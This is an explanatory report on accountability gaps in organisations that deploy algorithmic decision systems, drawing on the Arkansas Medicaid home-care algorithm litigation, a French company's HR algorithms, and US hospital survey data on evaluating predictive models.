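# Accountability gaps when an organisation deploys an algorithmic decision system

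## The duties that come with an algorithmic decision system, and what counts as a gap

An algorithmic decision system consists of software that makes decisions about people or cases, or recommends decisions to staff, and the people and procedures around it. Lenders use such systems to assess creditworthiness, insurers to classify customers, and employers to rank job applicants. An organisation that deploys one takes on new duties, which include fitting the software into the office's routines, checking that it performs, and looking after the data it runs on. The organisation has an accountability gap when nobody is responsible for one of these duties, or when the person responsible cannot carry it out or cannot do so impartially.

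A definition of an algorithmic decision system has to include software that only advises, because its output can decide some cases without human review. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a post. A program scores each CV by comparing it with the CVs of people the firm hired in the past, and a recruiter reads the thirty with the highest scores. The recruiter formally chooses whom to interview, but the score alone rejected the other 370 applications, which nobody read. An expert report from the German consumer federation vzbv (2019) covers both systems that people use to judge consumers and systems that decide with no person involved. Köszegi, of TU Wien, sets the threshold at the point where algorithms replace human judgement in whole or in part.

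The employer here is the deploying organisation because it uses the system in its own work, whoever built it. Any outside company it paid to build or supply the system is the vendor.

### Seven tasks

A usable list of the work involved comes from Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, who gathered problems of responsibility from earlier research and practical examples and turned them into guidelines with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, a body that represents Austrian employees. They break the work into seven tasks, which they name more than they define. For the applicant-ranking program the tasks come to roughly this:

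- Deciding whether to introduce the system: someone with the power to commit the firm weighs whether software should rank applicants at all, and later whether it should go on doing so.
- Development: programmers choose what the score should predict, then write and train the software that computes it.
- Implementation: someone fits the finished program into the firm's procedures, staffing and training, for instance by settling when recruiters see the score and what they do if they disagree with it.
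- Everyday use: recruiters read the ranking and follow it or overrule it, one vacancy after another.
- Security: someone keeps people without permission from reading or altering the system and the applicants' files.
- Data management: someone keeps the data that the program learns from and runs on accurate, suitable, correctable and lawful.
- Evaluation: someone tests, before and during use, whether the ranking picks out suitable people and whom it harms.

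Programmers often say "implementation" when they mean writing the code. Here it means only the fitting-in, which begins once there is something to fit.

The list depends on some division of labour. Adensamer and colleagues had in mind organisations with a hierarchy and a fair number of employees, and warn that their scheme may not suit very small or very flat ones. In a firm of twelve people, one person may well hold four of the seven tasks, but all seven still need doing and the firm still has to settle who does each.

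*Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"; Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022), a shortened German version of the paper, works through an invented case similar to the small firms where these questions cause the most difficulty. A mid-sized recruitment agency with four owners wants software to match vacancies with the people in its database. Its small IT department handles only administration and minor maintenance, so the agency pays an outside company to develop the software. Two of the owners run the project, two employees will try the system out, and the agency will evaluate the results after six months. The vendor has taken on development, but it takes on the other six tasks only if somebody arranges for it to do so.

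### Responsibility, accountability and authority

English speakers use "responsibility" and "accountability" almost interchangeably, and many other languages do not distinguish them. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), lists French, Spanish, German and Japanese among the languages with no exact equivalent for "accountability". McGrath and Whitty, in *Accountability and responsibility defined* (2018), sought definitions that do not overlap. They define responsibility as the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability as the liability for ensuring that it is done satisfactorily.

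In practice, responsibility and accountability differ in whether they can be delegated. A head of recruitment can make a colleague responsible for checking the rankings every month, but still has to answer for it if the checks never happen. Adensamer and colleagues, who adopt the two definitions, add that accountability arising from law or from an organisation's own structure mostly cannot be delegated.

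Bovens, a public administration scholar writing about European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disagreed about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, even if no consequences follow. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually has to leave enforcement to parliament.

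On this account, transparency is not enough for accountability. If an employee at the recruitment agency tests the software and saves the results in a shared folder, the results are only visible within the agency. A forum exists if the owners read them, ask why older candidates score badly, and can halt the pilot if they are not satisfied with the answer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reduces the model to four things that any such arrangement has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The paper points out that the accountable party may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, such as a corporate officer, and that the people harmed, or their representatives, have a claim to a place in the forum. At the agency, those people would be the candidates the software never put forward.

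Other writers define responsibility and accountability differently. Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom taking responsibility means absorbing uncertainty in a decision. Algorithms do that, so in their vocabulary an algorithm can take responsibility, although nobody can hold it accountable for its errors. If responsibility is instead defined as an obligation, the software has none, and every duty in the list above falls to a person or a group of people. That definition is more useful to an organisation working out who should do what. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday praise and blame from rule-governed systems of incentives and sanctions, and concludes that organisations often have good moral reasons to write such systems into their internal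 rules.

Authority is the permission and access needed to change, correct or stop the system. A person can have either of the other two without it. For example, an employee may have a clear duty to correct false entries in candidates' files but lack the login needed to do so.

### Four kinds of gap

These duties are hard to meet when a system first arrives, because it changes jobs that people had understood. Adensamer and colleagues describe caseworkers whose work changes from judging individual files to controlling and questioning a computer system, but whose training stays the same. Power also often moves to outside developers who know less about the daily work. Four kinds of gap can arise.

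The simplest gap is a duty that nobody holds. The recruitment agency had not decided who would fit the software into its existing procedures or who would handle data protection complaints. Adensamer and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum". They also use the term for duties that an organisation has assigned too vaguely for anyone to tell who holds them. Many people have a part in the system, including managers, developers, testers, security specialists and the staff who use it, so each can assume that a given duty belongs to someone else.

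A duty can also fall to someone who lacks the authority to carry it out. For example, a recruiter may have to answer for fair shortlists but not be allowed to depart from the ranking or ask anyone to change it. Adensamer and colleagues write, "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." This is a claim about what is fair, and employers can and do ignore it. When they do, the duty is assigned but still goes undone. Even when someone has formal authority, using it can be burdensome. Adensamer and colleagues cite a 2020 study of the Austrian employment service, which had commissioned a system for job placement. Advisers could reject the system's suggestions, but they had to explain each rejection and did not have to explain an acceptance. Each rejection took time that the adviser would otherwise have spent with the job seeker.

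Another problem arises when the person who holds a duty would be judging their own work. One of the agency's two project leaders, a trained computer scientist, manages the data and shares responsibility for security. She is also due to evaluate the system with the other project leader. If poor data lead to bad matches, she will have to report on her own failing. She may do so honestly, but nobody else in the firm could tell whether she had. A small firm can easily end up in this position, because the one owner who understands software is the natural choice for every task that involves it.

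The last kind is the shared duty, which several people hold while each relies on the others. Both project leaders at the agency are responsible for making sure the software meets its targets, and each might assume that the other is watching the figures. According to the German paper, sharing can cause problems but need not, and that seems right. Two people who both check the figures will catch more than one person would, and one can cover if the other falls ill or resigns. Sharing turns into a gap only when the holders have not agreed who acts first, or when each takes the other's silence to mean that all is well. An organisation chart will not show whether this has happened, so a shared duty is a reason to ask the people who hold it.

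There is limited evidence that shared duties lapse. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities in relation to the implementation of clinical research results*, a study of Swedish health research funders, notes that collective responsibility might leave implementation as no one's responsibility, but presents this as theory, not as a finding. Adensamer and colleagues report that people working in groups tend to leave responsibility to others, and that the same holds when they work with an automated system. They also cite a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which suggests that people shift blame for bad outcomes more easily when they have delegated a task to a machine than to another person. If so, a recruiter who is shown a ranking may feel that the duty to judge is already shared, even when working alone.

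### Two older problems

These gaps resemble two problems that philosophers and political theorists have discussed for longer, but they are worth distinguishing because the remedies differ.

One is the problem of many hands. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Blaming individuals risks punishing people who could not have prevented the harm. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) added that blaming only the organisation either condemns all its members equally or excuses them all. Thompson thinks that investigators can pursue individuals much further than they usually do. For example, the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone involved could offer it, and then no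 one would be responsible. Even so, the individual mistakes added together sometimes cannot account for all the damage. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it.

The problem of many hands and accountability gaps can occur separately. If all seven tasks at the recruitment agency have capable holders, but each holder makes a small, forgivable misjudgement and together these shut out a whole group of candidates, the agency has a problem of many hands but no unassigned duty. If no one has the job of evaluating the software and it works well by luck, there is a gap even though nobody is to blame for anything yet. Adensamer and colleagues call the two issues related but not identical, although they also present the responsibility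 vacuum as the counterpart of many hands within an organisation.

The other problem is the "responsibility gap", a phrase the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. We ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because we assume they can foresee and control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither of them could, even in principle, have predicted. Blaming them would then be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that established ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Others dispute this, including Nyholm, who has proposed looking among the humans involved for the right people to hold responsible.

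Much of the organisational question remains, whoever is right about that. Suppose the ranking program learns to mark down applicants with a gap in their employment history, and nobody could have foreseen it. Anyone could still have established, before the first applicant applied, whether someone had the job of reviewing rejected applications each month and could switch the program off. This only requires going down the list of tasks and asking who does each one, and Adensamer and colleagues built a digital tool, VerA, for the purpose. If nobody does a task, a manager can appoint someone immediately. If anything, unpredictable software makes that appointment more urgent.

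Neither of the older problems has so direct a remedy. If Matthias is right, appointing someone does not give that person the foresight needed to blame them fairly. The contrast is less sharp for the problem of many hands, because it has a forward-looking form as well as a backward-looking one, as *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* notes. Thompson's answer in 2017 was to name overseers in advance, with the duty to watch how an organisation works and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect that duty. This creates a new duty and assigns it to someone, which is much the same as filling an accountability gap before it does harm, but it does not divide up the blame for a disaster that many people have already caused.

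Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that the two requirements conflict, since people learn how an organisation really works by being close to those inside it. The agency's computer scientist has the knowledge but isn't independent, while an outsider would at first lack the knowledge. Appointing an overseer is easier than meeting both requirements, but it still takes someone with the authority to appoint. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, which is mainly about self-driving cars, points out that loose networks of companies with no clear hierarchy often develop such technology, so it is difficult to determine in advance who is in charge. A recruitment agency and its vendor form a very small network, but no manager has authority over both.

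## Implementation: fitting the system into the organisation's work

Suppose the recruitment agency's vendor has delivered working matching software. The programmers think their job is finished, and the owners see the software as something they have bought. Someone still has to turn the agency's policy into settings, connect the program to the existing candidate files, decide who sees the matches and what they may do with them, train those people, write rules for overruling a match, and give candidates and staff somewhere to complain. Most of these steps require a decision that only one side can make, using knowledge that the other side has. For example, a programmer knows that the software has a cut-off score, but only an owner can say how many poor matches the agency will accept to avoid missing a good one. If neither raises the matter, the cut-off stays at whatever value the programmer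 left it.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas went through all of these steps, and they became public because residents sued the state. Through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, the state pays for carers so that disabled and elderly people can live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care they needed (The Markup, 2020). Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position, received 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment (*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, 2020).

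In January 2016 Arkansas merged two older programmes into one, ARChoices, and began calculating hours of care with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs ARChoices, says federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. An assessor interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software used about 60 of these answers to assign the person to a category, which determined their number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

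The algorithm came from interRAI, an international non-profit coalition of health researchers that licenses its assessment tools to software companies. A vendor, the Center for Information Management, had built it into software for Arkansas.

The change cut hours for nearly half of the people on the programme, according to Tech Policy Press. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the programme served 8,800 people. State officials said that a substantial share had gained hours, while recipients complained that the state could produce no data on changes in either direction. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. She said that neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why.

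Ledgerwood and an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs, sued in federal court in 2016. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, knew a computer was involved but learned of the algorithm only after filing the suit. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas heard the case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, without a jury on 26–28 October. Brant Fries, a professor who had developed interRAI's algorithms, explained how the calculation worked, and De Liban asked whether Fries could sort one person's assessment into a category himself. Fries looked over Jacobs's numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted a mistake and said the state would restore her hours.

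The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had harmed about 19% of recipients. After the trial, it came to light that the vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. Douglas Zimmer, the vendor's president, called the miscoding "an error on our part". About the diabetes omission, he said, "As far as we knew, we were doing it the right way."

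Nobody seems to have had the job of checking that the software ran the algorithm Arkansas meant to use. InterRAI licensed its tools and left the installation to others. The vendor believed it had the right version, and the department relied on the vendor. De Liban told the court that no one at the department had caught the mistake until the lawsuit. Assessors saw only the resulting number of hours. Yet finding the error required little more than one person's file and someone who knew the algorithm.

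The rulings that followed addressed different issues. In the judgment of 1 November 2016 in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Jacobs won on notice, meaning what the state had to tell people about the change. The state defeated the claim that it had no ascertainable standards for allocating care. It then rewrote its notices and resumed using the algorithm.

Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of a later ruling in the case. The 43% covers only the plaintiffs, though writers sometimes quote it as if it described the whole programme. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using RUGs for anyone, because the department had not properly announced the nature of the change when it adopted the rule. The department issued a new rule,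 the judge lifted the ban, and in April 2019 the Supreme Court of Arkansas, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), dismissed the appeal as moot. The courts did not base any of these decisions on who should have checked the software.

### Settings and records

Fries does not accept that leaving out diabetes was an error. New York used the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions very marginal, although his report found the other a slightly better match for Arkansas. Even if he is right, that does not excuse the department. The choice affected the care of about a fifth of recipients, so it was a policy decision, and a software company made it without knowing there was a choice.

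Settings get overlooked because managers see them as technical and programmers assume a manager has already approved them. At least one setting in the RUGs algorithm was clearly the state's to decide. The algorithm fixed only the proportions between categories, so that people at one level of need might receive two or three times the care of those at another, and the state set the number of hours. Officials could therefore make everyone's care more or less generous without changing the algorithm.

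Where the policy is a body of law, the translation is much longer and programmers have to interpret the law as they go. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron describes how coders in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s, causing pregnant women, among others, to lose Medicaid coverage they were due. More recently, KFF Health News found in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* that Michigan's eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte runs, has wrongly moved people with disabilities to more limited benefits or denied them coverage.

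The next handoff is between the people who build the system and the people who control the records it will use. *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) follows two personnel algorithms in 2016 and 2017 at "Digix", a pseudonym for a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees. One suggested online training courses to employees, and the other scored applicants' CVs against job advertisements. The data scientists wanted as much data as they could get, including gender, which they argued would help them correct existing bias. The legal experts, backed by human resources, wanted to define and justify every item in advance and to leave gender out.

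That decision was defensible, but it separated control of the inputs from responsibility for the results. Employees were lukewarm about the suggested courses, and some complained that too many were in English. The data scientists refused to take responsibility for the outcome, blaming missing data and a catalogue that consisted mostly of English courses. Their explanation had some merit, but they also conceded that they had not examined the data closely enough before building on it. This suggests that nobody on either side had asked early on whether the company's records could support the product it wanted.

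### Who sees the result, and what they know about it

Digix did decide who would see each result. Training suggestions went to the employee, not their manager, so that people could ignore them freely. CV scores went only to recruiters, who could also ignore them.

It is less clear how free the recruiters would be in practice. Digix received more than 100,000 CVs a year for 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, and the project was meant to spare recruiters from reading the irrelevant ones. In a test, recruiters picked their top twenty CVs for a post by hand, and the algorithm's selection matched theirs 84% of the time. Of every ten CVs, the algorithm dropped one or two that a recruiter had kept. The data scientist in charge called this "socially acceptable" and could not fully explain the differences. The recruiters had read every CV in the test. If they later read only the highest-scoring ones, they would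 not notice that the algorithm had dropped CVs they would have wanted.

Coron worked at Digix as project manager for the training algorithm, which gave the researchers more than 230 internal documents and an unusually close view. But they formally interviewed only two people, both data scientists, so the study includes little of the recruiters' perspective and none of the applicants'.

Training is easy to leave out because the system runs without it. In Arkansas, De Liban says, nurses told people, "It's not me; it's the computer." One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but assessors needed to be taught what the question was for. De Liban also says the same people got very different scores from one assessment to the next when their condition had not changed. Fries says studies suggest this is rare.

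When asked whether interRAI should find a way to explain its algorithm to the people affected, Fries first said that it probably should, and later that this was a job for whoever implements the system. The second answer is reasonable, but in Arkansas the vendor implementing the system had picked the wrong version, and the department implementing it with them had not noticed. Adensamer and colleagues mention a proposal to supply each system with a leaflet, like the one in a box of medicine, that sets out its data, assumptions, intended uses and known side effects. The developer would have to write most of the leaflet, but the deploying organisation would still need to give staff time to read it.

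### Why each side expects the other to do it

Interviews with people who build these systems suggest that such lapses are common. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about products that used machine learning. Most of the difficulties concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process. Smaller organisations and those new to machine learning struggled more and had little advice to draw on.

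In two of the organisations, the handoff was distant. In one, a team of eight built a health product for a government client and heard from the client only when something went wrong. In the other, a firm wanted software for quality control in its production process and gave the modelling to four data scientists at another company. The outside team built the model, ran it and supplied its results through a ready-made interface. The firm clearly had the stronger bargaining position, but that would help it only if it knew which changes to ask for.

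The interviews are several years old. Of the 45 people interviewed, 23 worked mainly on machine learning, only five were managers, and none were clients. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the handoff looks to the people who build the product, but much weaker evidence of what the client thought it had taken on.

*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a smaller Dutch study, covers more of the client's side. The researchers interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisers who had worked on public-sector algorithms, nearly all of them for social security, and counted how often each role came up. Developers were mentioned 189 times, the people who would use the system 107 times, policy-makers 92 times, and those it would affect, mostly citizens, 22 times. Developers were the most mentioned role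 for every task except using the model. Monitoring, the phase after the system goes live, came up 10 times, compared with 90 for evaluation.

Counting mentions is a crude measure, since a complaint that users were missing from a phase counted as a mention of users in that phase. People's remarks are more informative. A manager relied on "the technical teams' judgment" about errors and bias. A developer found it hard to get a clear answer about how the municipality would use the model, and said, "we don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results." Another developer thought that users needed training to remind them that the decision was theirs. None of these people is obviously shirking, but the manager treats the system's limits as a technical subject and the first developer treats its use as the client's business, so neither takes on the job of explaining the limits to users.

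Newer software doesn't remove the difficulty. A 2025 account describes three episodes, "the lost escalation", "the silent alert" and "the divergent glossary", from a multi-agency healthcare programme that used a language model to analyse its information. In each, the model's explanations failed because the data held no record of what people had committed to do. These episodes are illustrations and don't show how often this happens. Still, even a better model can't find out who agreed to act on an alert if nobody wrote it down.

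### Overruling the system

An override rule sets out when staff may depart from the system's result, who must approve the change and what staff must record. Fries says that he advises clients to leave some room to adjust results and to protect people already on a programme from sudden cuts, and that Arkansas did not take this advice. But federal officials limited the state's freedom to do so. In an email filed in court, a federal Medicaid official wrote that Arkansas "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours" and that the federal agency would not approve a subjective method, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Arkansas officials also had their own reason to limit discretion: they said that the old system invited favouritism, although recipients saw no evidence of it. A narrower rule, allowing assessors to send an implausible result back for a second look, might have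 met both concerns.

Without any such rule, the assessor who sat in Dobbs's home and faced most of her anger had no power over the hours. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it.

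The Arkansas assessors fit the description only in part, since they could at least blame the computer. Digix's recruiters were more exposed because the company formally left the choice to them. When anyone questioned the quality of the results, the data scientists answered that the algorithms only made recommendations and that the user decided. That was formally correct, and the company had explained the algorithm to the recruiters and consulted them while building it. But the data scientists did the programming, so a recruiter who spotted a bad score could set it aside and report it, but depended on them to prevent the error from recurring.

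Formal permission to disagree may also have little effect. The Austrian employment service's system, which Doris Allhutter and colleagues studied in 2020, sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and advisers had to justify only their disagreements with it. If a justification takes five minutes of a fifteen-minute appointment, an adviser will disagree only with glaring errors and accept the result in doubtful cases. The rule also gives managers a distorted picture, because their files will contain every reason for disagreeing but no record of the doubts advisers had about results they accepted. Asking for reasons is a sensible guard against favouritism, but an employer could also ask for them on a random sample of acceptances.

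Staff with real discretion can and do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment with a tool that sometimes showed faulty scores by accident. According to Adensamer and colleagues, the scores influenced the workers, but they made reasonable choices about which to overrule. They could compare each score with the caller's report and were allowed to act when the two differed.

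Laboratory results are less encouraging. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave people a fault-diagnosis aid that worked well at first and then gave wrong advice, and all of them checked it less than they should have. Other experiments cited by Adensamer and colleagues found that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly. Holding staff to account may therefore make them more careful, but it will not correct wrong decisions in an office like the Arkansas one, where a careful assessor could have become surer that the hours were wrong but could not have changed them.

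### Somewhere to complain

Complaints can reveal errors that staff miss, provided they reach someone who can change the software. When Digix's employees complained on the internal social network that some course suggestions were irrelevant, the company sent every participant an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Job applicants could not complain about the CV scores because they did not know the scores existed. The people running the project knew this and did not treat it as a serious problem.

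Arkansas had a formal right of appeal. De Liban says that at one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. Even a successful appeal helps only the person who brings it because, as Tech Policy Press points out, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too. In Idaho, where the state had built its own formula for home-care budgets, a lawyer for the people affected said that those hearing appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

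An appeal system of this kind can leave recipients responsible for finding the errors. After the Arkansas department learned that its software miscoded cerebral palsy, officials discussed by email whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed against a software fault that the department had not found. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

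Adensamer and colleagues recommend formal channels for staff as well as outsiders. Staff see many cases, so they can notice patterns that no single recipient could. The assessor who met the amputee needed a way to tell a programmer, or at least someone who could reach one, that the question about feet was producing nonsense.

After Arkansas replaced RUGs, its appeals process failed in a new way. In *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022), Legal Aid of Arkansas describes three clients who were receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week when the new system arrived. The department ended one client's care and cut the others' hours. All three had asked to keep their care until a hearing, but they lost it for two to three months anyway. The department conceded that this was a mistake and restored their care once they sued or their lawyer contacted it. Several of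 its divisions and offices share the work of ending or reducing services, so a request to keep care until a hearing has to reach the right one in time.

Nebraska now faces a similar dispute. Families there say that the results of a newly adopted interRAI assessment do not match their relatives' lives (Reyes, 2026, *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives*). A contractor is reviewing the tool, and advocates have asked the governor to suspend the funding cuts that followed from its results until the review is over (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). Suspending the cuts would mean some months of overspending if the tool proves sound, whereas continuing them would leave disabled people without care during the review if it proves faulty.

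## Evaluation: checking that the system works, before and during use

In Nebraska, the assessment tool is under review while cuts based on its results are already being made. Evaluation should start before an organisation relies on a system and continue for as long as staff use it. Organisations easily neglect this duty because it is hard to tell from daily use alone whether a system works.

### What an evaluator needs

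Suppose a hospital buys software that reads patients' records and flags those who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The evaluator first needs a stated target. "Find patients with sepsis" is too vague because it doesn't specify how early the flag must come or how many false alarms the nurses can handle. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), which concerns another branch of medicine, recommends that hospitals settle five things before introducing a system: the intended patients, the clinical pathway (the course of care it will join), the expected benefit, the failures they will not accept, and the conditions under which staff should not use it. Without these decisions, the evaluator can measure the system's performance but has no standard for judging whether it is good enough.

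The evaluator also needs something to compare the flags with, such as later diagnoses or the performance of the old procedure, which has to be measured before it is replaced. At Digix, the French telecommunications company, the software's choices of CVs were compared with the recruiters' own. This showed how far the software agreed with the recruiters, but not whether either picked people who turned out to be good at the job.

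*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dolin and others which found that true outcomes often arrive late, cost a lot to collect or never become available. A recruitment agency, for instance, does not learn how a candidate it passed over would have done. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. If nurses give extra help to a patient whom the software flags as likely to fall, and the patient does not fall, the flag will look like a false alarm.

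An organisation needs data from its own cases even when the vendor supplies test results. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the leading American supplier of hospital record systems, scored 0.63 in outside validation, far below its advertised performance. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The paper attributes most failures of this kind to differences between the patients used to test a model and the patients a hospital treats.

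Even a good test goes out of date, so the evaluator needs a schedule for repeating it. The hospital might compare flags with diagnoses every quarter and whenever the vendor updates the software. Without a schedule, checks happen only when someone has spare time or a patient complains.

A hospital sets a threshold for action by deciding in advance which results are bad enough to require a response. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), about software that reads prostate biopsies, suggests triggers such as a rise in missed cancers, repeated quality-control failures, or worse results after a change of scanner or a software update. Without a threshold, managers have to argue each time about whether a disappointing figure requires action, and the people who chose the system can usually find a reason to delay a response.

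The results then have to reach someone who can act on them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) says that when performance declines, the hospital can review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict the use of or withdraw the system. An analyst who compares flags with diagnoses usually has no authority to order any of these, so the system stays as it is if the analyst's reports have no designated recipient.

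### When the cases change and the code does not

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose a screening tool catches 80% of people who have an illness and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If it screens 1,000 people and 100 have the illness, about 47% of the people it flags are ill. A year later the illness has become rarer, and only 20 of the next 1,000 people have it. Now only about 14% of those flagged are ill.

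| | 100 true cases | 20 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% |
| True cases missed | 20 | 4 |
| Share of all 1,000 people classified correctly | 89% | 90% |

If a tool flags 80% of true cases and 10% of other people, and *p* is the proportion of people who are true cases, the share of flags that are correct is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). As *p* falls, the tool produces fewer correct flags and slightly more wrong ones, even though its two error rates stay the same.

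Most of the other figures seem to have improved, with fewer flags, fewer missed cases and slightly higher overall accuracy. Accuracy is almost meaningless here, since a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of the second group correctly. Nurses would make more wasted visits, but each nurse sees only a few flags and may decide that false alarms are normal, then start ignoring the flags. Only someone assigned to compare flags with outcomes would find that the share of correct flags had dropped from nearly half to one in seven.

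If the number of true cases rose to 300, the tool would miss 60 people instead of 20, even though 77% of its flags would be right and staff would have good reason to trust them. In practice, the two error rates may also change, because cases can become easier or harder to recognise when different people are ill.

Small organisations have more trouble detecting such changes. An office with a tenth as many people would go from about 17 flags, 8 of them correct, to about 11 flags, one or two of them correct. But even if nothing had changed, a batch of 11 flags would contain two or fewer correct ones about one time in twenty. The office has to pool several batches before it can be confident that the tool has become less accurate, and it keeps using the tool in the meantime.

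Missed cases take more work to find because the evaluator has to examine people the tool did not flag. In the second group, four of the 886 unflagged people are missed cases, so a random sample of 100 would probably include none of them.

If a project ends at launch, nobody is left to do any of this. The project team tests the tool while true cases are common, gets good results and moves on to other work. The budget closes, and the vendor has delivered what it promised. The recruitment agency with four owners does plan to evaluate its matching software after six months, but it has not arranged for anyone to watch for changes after that. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review of medical applications, recommends that health systems treat adoption as a change in how they deliver care rather than as a software purchase. That would mean budgeting for someone's time every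 year the tool is in use.

### What American hospitals report

US hospitals provide unusually detailed figures on evaluation. The American Hospital Association, which represents them, surveys them about information technology every year and asks whoever knows most about the subject to respond. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a report for the federal health department's technology policy office, analyses the results. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest.

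In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record systems, for example to estimate a patient's risk of readmission. Of the hospitals using it, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after introduction. These three figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. Only 71% checked all or most of their models for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% after introduction.

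Most of the hospitals outside those totals answered "don't know" rather than "none". The "don't know" share was 15% for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for checks after introduction. At some of these hospitals, a clinical department may be testing its own models without telling the technology staff. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's technology cannot say whether its models have been tested for bias, quite possibly nobody has tested them.

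Chang and colleagues also break down the 2024 results by hospital type. The percentages appear to show how many hospitals checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
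| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Hospital size makes less difference than belonging to a hospital system. The rate of accuracy checks differs by 9 percentage points between the smallest and largest hospitals, and by 35 between independent hospitals and members of a system. A small hospital in a system can presumably use the system's analysts, while an independent one has to find its own. For-profit hospitals reported high and nearly identical rates for all three checks, possibly because a few chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

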